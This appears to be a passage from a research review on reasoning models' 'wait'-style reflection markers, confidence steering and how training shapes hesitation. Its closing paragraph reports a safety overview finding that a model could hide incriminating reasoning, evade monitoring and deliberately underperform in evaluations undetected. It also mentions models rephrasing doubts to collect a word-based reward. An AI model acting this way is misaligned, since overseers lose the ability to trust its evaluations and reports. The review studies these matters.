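Reflection can depend on confidence and still contribute little to accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and its first answer is right on 900. It checks its answer whenever its confidence is below some threshold, which happens on 600 questions, including 80 of the 100 it first got wrong. The checks correct ten wrong answers and spoil five right ones. Confidence determines when the model checks, but the checks raise accuracy only from 90% to 90.5%. Raising the model's confidence would therefore lead to far fewer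 checks and almost the same accuracy.

*Backtracking is Decorative* is compatible with this picture. In the one model it analyzes in detail, the mechanism behind backtracking includes a component that evaluates whether the current attempt is correct, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues mean by confidence. However, the paper reports that steering along a few directions cannot reproduce the step that combines this evaluation with other signals, while Cheng and colleagues changed backtracking with a single direction. Both findings can be right if the confidence direction changes the evaluation but not the combining step, but nobody seems to have tested this.

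Calling reflection "decorative" still overstates the evidence. The word fits most reflections after a candidate answer, since over 90% of those in Kang and colleagues' data were confirmatory, but it fits less well early in a trace, where raising the model's confidence appears to reduce accuracy somewhat.

### What models do without steering

Steering shows what can make a model backtrack, but the model may not rely on the same signal as much when it isn't steered. Cheng and colleagues raise this caveat about their own results. When they steered at a single token, they typically added a vector as large as the model's average activation, which may be a much larger change than any that occurs in normal use.

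The unsteered model's activations are a better guide to normal behavior. Cheng and colleagues measured how closely these activations aligned with the confidence direction at each candidate answer, and correlated this alignment with whether the model stopped there. For this test, they used a sample in which about half of the candidate answers were final, which raised the highest possible correlation to 0.87. The correlation was 0.64 for Qwen, 0.49 for Olmo and zero for the distilled model. For Qwen and Olmo, alignment also predicted stopping in traces with wrong answers (0.58 and 0.36), whereas stated confidence did not.

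The result for the distilled model is puzzling because steering along the same direction strongly changed its behavior. Even without steering, greater alignment with that direction went with a lower probability of a backtracking word (correlation −0.46). Both findings can hold because the model may continue without writing "wait". More than a third of its earlier candidate answers are followed by some other word, which may introduce a restatement of the answer. Confidence may therefore affect how this model continues more than whether it continues.

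Measuring activations along a direction can also give different results from steering along it. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was right from how strongly the activations aligned with their reflection direction at the end of the reasoning. The AUROC was 85.0 for the 14B Qwen distillation and 77.2 for the 8B Llama distillation, but only 56.4 for QwQ-32B. They take this as evidence that uncertainty triggers reflection. The results show that activations along the direction carry information about correctness in two of the models, but the activations were measured after all reflection had ended, so they can't show what triggered it.

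Internal confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the answer. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey trained versions of Qwen3-8B to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When told to use that word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered toward higher confidence. Other words did not have this effect. The test did not measure reflection, but it raises the possibility that a rewarded phrase makes a model hesitate less without making its answer more likely to be right.

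Cheng and colleagues noticed that some unsteered traces end in resignation, with a remark about how much time has been spent and a decision to settle for the current answer. They conclude that high confidence may be enough to end a trace but is not necessary.

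## Does reasoning training teach models to hesitate when it matters?

Reasoning training makes models express doubt much more often, but there is little evidence that it makes them do so at the right moments. One reason is that most models seem to learn to hesitate from their training text, and how often they do so depends on that text and on later training.

### Where "wait" comes from

The idea that models discover reflection by themselves comes largely from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model of that name. An experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained only by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers and no example traces to copy. Three experts chose ten reflective words, including "wait", "however" and "check", and the number of times the model used them rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between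 steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The counts aren't adjusted for response length, so some of the rise may come from longer responses.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was built, already showed a fair amount of reflection before reasoning training. Its responses to 500 MATH questions included words such as "aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but this did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. A model can also learn to correct itself without using such words. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to replicate R1's training in which the model made complex self-corrections but never produced anything like R1-Zero's "Wait, wait."

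In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the 18 runs. One of the trained models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reached 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not take its place.

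Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had the opposite effect. Of 14 models trained this way whose base model lacked the word, 13 began using it, with a median of 3.54 uses per 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, and its rate rose from 0.04 after the main pretraining to 4.03 after the next stage, which included reasoning traces. These comparisons show at which stage models picked up the word but not which examples taught it to them. Still, they fit the explanation that models reflect on easy problems out of habit.

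Reinforcement learning can amplify an existing habit. When OLMo-3's developers applied it directly to the base model, the rate of "wait" rose from about 5 to about 12.7. Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the same base and saw no similar increase. In another experiment, their GRPO training removed a "wait" habit that fine-tuning had introduced. The amount of visible hesitation therefore depends on training details that have no obvious connection to how often the model is wrong.

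### More alarms, and more false ones

Saying "wait" more often would be an improvement if the model did so mainly after mistakes. To test this, Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue from each version. They recorded whether a reflection marker such as "wait" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate *H* is the share of flawed versions that led to a marker, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct versions that did.

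Two standard quantities from signal detection theory summarize the result. Sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is zero when markers are equally common after errors and correct steps. The criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which falls as markers become more common overall. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning from the base model raised sensitivity and lowered the criterion, so the model became better at distinguishing flawed steps from correct ones but also more likely to write "wait" after either.

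Training can make a model better at detecting errors while making each "wait" slightly weaker evidence of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a marker follows 20% of errors and 5% of correct steps before training (*d*′ = 0.80, *c* = 1.24), and 60% and 20% afterwards (*d*′ = 1.09, *c* = 0.29). The trained model misses far fewer errors, but if 50 of every 1,000 steps contain an error, the share of markers that follow one falls from 17% (10 of about 58) to 14% (30 of 220).

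The test is also easier than real use in one respect. The researchers inserted the error, so it may have been something the model was unlikely to write, and therefore easier to detect than the model's own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning also increased OLMo-3's rate of "wait" more on grade-school problems than on harder ones. Before it, the model wrote "wait" 4.62 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 5.03 times on the harder AIME 2024. Afterwards, the rates were 17.10 on GSM8K and 7.37 on AIME. AIME traces are normally much longer, so they may still contain more uses in total.

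### Which behaviors go with right answers

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviors that become common in reasoning models with those that accompany right answers. They ran 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, three with text only and three with text and images. The models included reasoning and conventional versions, in most cases from the same families. GPT-4o marked nine behaviors as present or absent in each of the 15,282 responses.

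Their main measure, behavioral lift, is the accuracy of responses that contain a behavior minus the accuracy of responses that don't. If a model is right in 50% of the responses where it voices doubt and 65% of the others, the lift of voiced doubt is −15 percentage points. The table shows four of the nine behaviors, and its middle columns give the range across benchmarks.

| Behavior | Share of responses, reasoning models | Share of responses, conventional models | Lift, text (points) | Lift, text and images (points) |
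|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Well-matched confidence | 18–66% | 25–68% | +79.6 | +72.2 |

Expressed uncertainty is three to seven times as common in the reasoning models, but responses that contain it are less accurate. Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning has one of the highest lifts, but is about equally common in both kinds of model. Nyandwi and colleagues call this confidence calibration, but it is a judgment about one response, not calibration in the usual sense. Longer responses explain part of the increase in expressed uncertainty, self-correction and hypothesis testing, but most of the gaps remain among responses of similar length.

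Expressed uncertainty looks less unfavorable when reasoning and conventional models are pooled than it does within either group. On questions with images, its lift is −30.2 points among reasoning models, −24.8 among conventional ones and −16.1 overall. Reasoning models express uncertainty far more often and are also more accurate on these questions, so pooling raises the accuracy of uncertain responses relative to the rest.

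The comparison with conventional models may also exaggerate what reasoning training adds. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of OLMo-3 before any reinforcement learning, and found expressed uncertainty in 33.1% of the reasoning version's responses but only 1.0% of the conventional version's. However, the base model for both versions already writes "wait" about five times per 1,000 tokens in Kou and colleagues' data. Fine-tuning for ordinary conversation therefore seems to remove hesitation that was already in the base model and that fine-tuning for reasoning preserves.

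### Voicing doubt and acting on it

Hard questions could produce both doubt and errors, so Nyandwi and colleagues also compared responses to the same question. They had the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B answer 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each. For each problem where a behavior appeared in some responses but not others, they subtracted the accuracy without it from the accuracy with it, then averaged the differences. They did the same with the conventional version, and with two image-processing versions on MathVista, a set of math questions about pictures. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

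| Behavior | Reasoning, text | Conventional, text | Reasoning, images | Conventional, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | +0.6 | −9.4 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| Self-correction | +26.7 | +7.8 | +15.3 | +6.2 |
| Well-matched confidence | +30.5 | +51.8 | +18.6 | +34.2 |

For the reasoning version on text, the 95% confidence interval for expressed uncertainty runs from −2.1 to +3.4 points, so voiced doubt is almost no help in telling which attempts at a problem are right. Its negative lift across questions probably comes mostly from difficulty. Problems that the model always solves pull these averages toward zero, but they can't fully explain the result for expressed uncertainty, because they also dilute the average for self-correction, which still reaches +26.7.

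A model that self-corrects goes back and changes a step, which gives it a chance to repair a mistake, whereas a model that expresses uncertainty may write "I'm not sure about this" and continue as before. Among responses where GPT-4o detected at least one failure in the reasoning, those with a self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often.

A count of reflection markers can't separate self-correction from expressed uncertainty. In the examples Nyandwi and colleagues reviewed, "wait" and "actually" were typical of self-correction, while "maybe" and "I'm not sure" were typical of expressed uncertainty. Counting all these words together combines a behavior that has a positive lift with one that has a negative lift.

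In one experiment, prompting a model to express more doubt did not improve its accuracy. The prompt told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step and to add caveats even when fairly confident. The model then expressed uncertainty in nearly every response, so the presence of these expressions could no longer distinguish one answer from another. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on a harder set of math questions. It also fell by 3.5 points on GPQA, though that drop could be chance. The prompt changed other aspects of the responses too, so the losses can't be attributed to doubt alone.

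### A judge with the answer key

GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labeled each response, which makes some of the lifts hard to trust, most clearly the one for well-matched confidence. A model that reasons poorly, says so, and gives a tentative wrong answer has expressed the right amount of confidence. About 31% of wrong responses to text questions expressed uncertainty, but GPT-4o credited only 0.6% of them with well-matched confidence, so for wrong answers the label nearly duplicates the grade.

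Nyandwi and colleagues respond that the label also distinguishes among right answers. On text questions, GPT-4o applied it to 95.9% of responses with sound reasoning but only 3.4% of lucky guesses. This shows that the label reflects more than the final answer, but not whether it distinguishes among wrong answers. GPT-4o also decided which right answers were lucky.

Self-correction is less exposed to this problem because a revision is visible in the text, but a judge that knows the answer may still be more likely to label a change a correction when it leads to the right result. That could partly explain why the same-question result conflicts with that of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, who found that changes of plan in mathematics went with lower accuracy on the same problem. Their judge read only the start of each trace, while GPT-4o had the whole response and the answer. The two studies also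 used different models and definitions.

The same problem affects the recovery rate, the share of responses with a detected failure that still end in a right answer. Nyandwi and colleagues classify lucky guesses as failures, but a lucky guess has a right answer by definition, so every one counts as a recovery. On MATH-500, the recovery rate was 40.8% for reasoning models and 17.8% for conventional ones, which they take as a sign that reasoning models succeed by recovering from mistakes. Their figures imply that lucky guesses make up roughly two-thirds of those recoveries for both kinds of model.

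The labels for expressed uncertainty are more dependable, since GPT-4o only has to recognize doubt stated in the text. Its labels agreed well with those of three other language models (kappa of 0.71 to 0.79). A human check of 720 decisions about six behaviors found 95% agreement, which supports the labels more generally. However, Kou and colleagues warn that automated judges can reverse the trends in revision that human labels show.

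### Comparing counts between models

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, show by accident how much a small change in training data can affect hesitation. They wanted a 1.5B-parameter model to diagnose rare diseases from case descriptions. Its teacher, an 8B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, wrote 18,388 training traces after seeing the correct diagnoses. The teacher often referred to the diagnosis it had been given, with phrases such as "the ground truth is" followed by the disease. The researchers trained one student on the raw traces and another on the same traces with these phrases deleted, keeping all other settings identical.

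They then tested both students and the teacher on 2,000 cases without revealing the diagnosis, and counted self-correction phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "however". The last two columns of the table are calculated from their averages, accuracies and ratios of wrong to right.

| Model | Accuracy | Self-corrections per response | In right answers | In wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, raw traces | 17.2% | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
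| Student, filtered traces | 19.6% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Teacher | 15.5% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

All three models hedged and corrected themselves more when they were wrong, but the filtered student's difference in self-corrections could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.96 to 1.95. The right and wrong answers also come from different cases, so difficulty may explain some or all of the pattern.

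The number of self-corrections differs much more between models than between right and wrong answers. A right answer from the student trained on raw traces contains more than three times as many self-corrections as a wrong answer from the student trained on filtered traces, and twice as many as a wrong answer from the teacher. A single cut-off for all three models would therefore flag the first student's right answers before the other models' wrong ones.

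Singh and colleagues suggest that the first student learned from the raw traces to argue with a supposed correct diagnosis that it no longer had. It mentioned such a diagnosis in about a third of its responses, and the disease it named was wrong 89% of the time. This resembles the conflict between guess and result that Dang and colleagues describe. However, Singh and colleagues trained only one student of each kind and did not test their explanation directly.

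Larger models also differ in ways that accuracy does not explain. Kou and colleagues' figures for MATH-500 include these:

| Model | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 91.4% | less than 0.01 |
| openPangu-Embedded-7B-V1.1 | 95.8% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.4% | 0.91 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 93.0% | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 93.0% | 4.23 |

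Phi-4-reasoning and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are equally accurate, but one writes "wait" nearly three times as often as the other. Some models also mark doubt mainly with other words. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B was trained on reasoning traces but usually uses "but" or "perhaps", so a count of "wait" would make it seem to hesitate unusually rarely.

Hesitation counts are hard to compare even between models of the same family. In Nyandwi and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 on MATH-500, the 14B model expressed uncertainty in 59.7% of responses and was 92.3% accurate, while the 32B model did so in 29.4% and was 89.4% accurate. A count is therefore informative only relative to what the same model usually writes on similar questions. The diagnosis study is consistent with this, since wrong answers contained 1.3 to 1.5 times as many self-corrections as right ones in all three models, although the models' average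 counts differed by a factor of more than five.

### Training against reflection

Developers increasingly train models to write less, which could make hesitation either a better or a worse warning sign. Suppose a model's hesitation markers come partly from habit, and wrong traces contain ten more on average. If the number of habitual markers follows a bell curve across traces, with a standard deviation of 15, the AUROC is about 68. A length penalty that reduces the standard deviation to 5 would raise the AUROC to 92. But if the penalty also reduces the additional markers in wrong traces from ten to two, the AUROC would be 61, lower than it was without the penalty.

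The method of Yu and colleagues might favor the first outcome. A right answer earned less reward if it contained more markers or tokens than other right answers to the same problem, while a wrong answer earned nothing however many it contained. The reward therefore directly discouraged markers only in right answers, which could widen the gap. But a model can't determine in advance which of its answers will be right, so if markers become rarer in right traces, they will probably become rarer in wrong ones too.

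Because the method matches a list of words, a model could also earn the reward by rephrasing its doubts, as some models did when Kim and colleagues blocked hesitant words. Rephrasing alone can't explain Yu and colleagues' results, because the responses also became shorter. When they trained the 1.5B model with the penalty on markers but no length penalty, its responses were still 29.6% shorter than before training, and its accuracy was 5.6 points higher.

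No published study seems to have measured how well reflection markers predict error before and after such a penalty. The nearest evidence is Devic and colleagues' check on GRPO's length bias, but neither training method they compared penalized reflection.

Training can also affect what a trace reveals in ways unrelated to hesitation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its reasoning trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. These findings come largely from such adversarial tests and concern the detection of misconduct. The overview has no figures on reflection.
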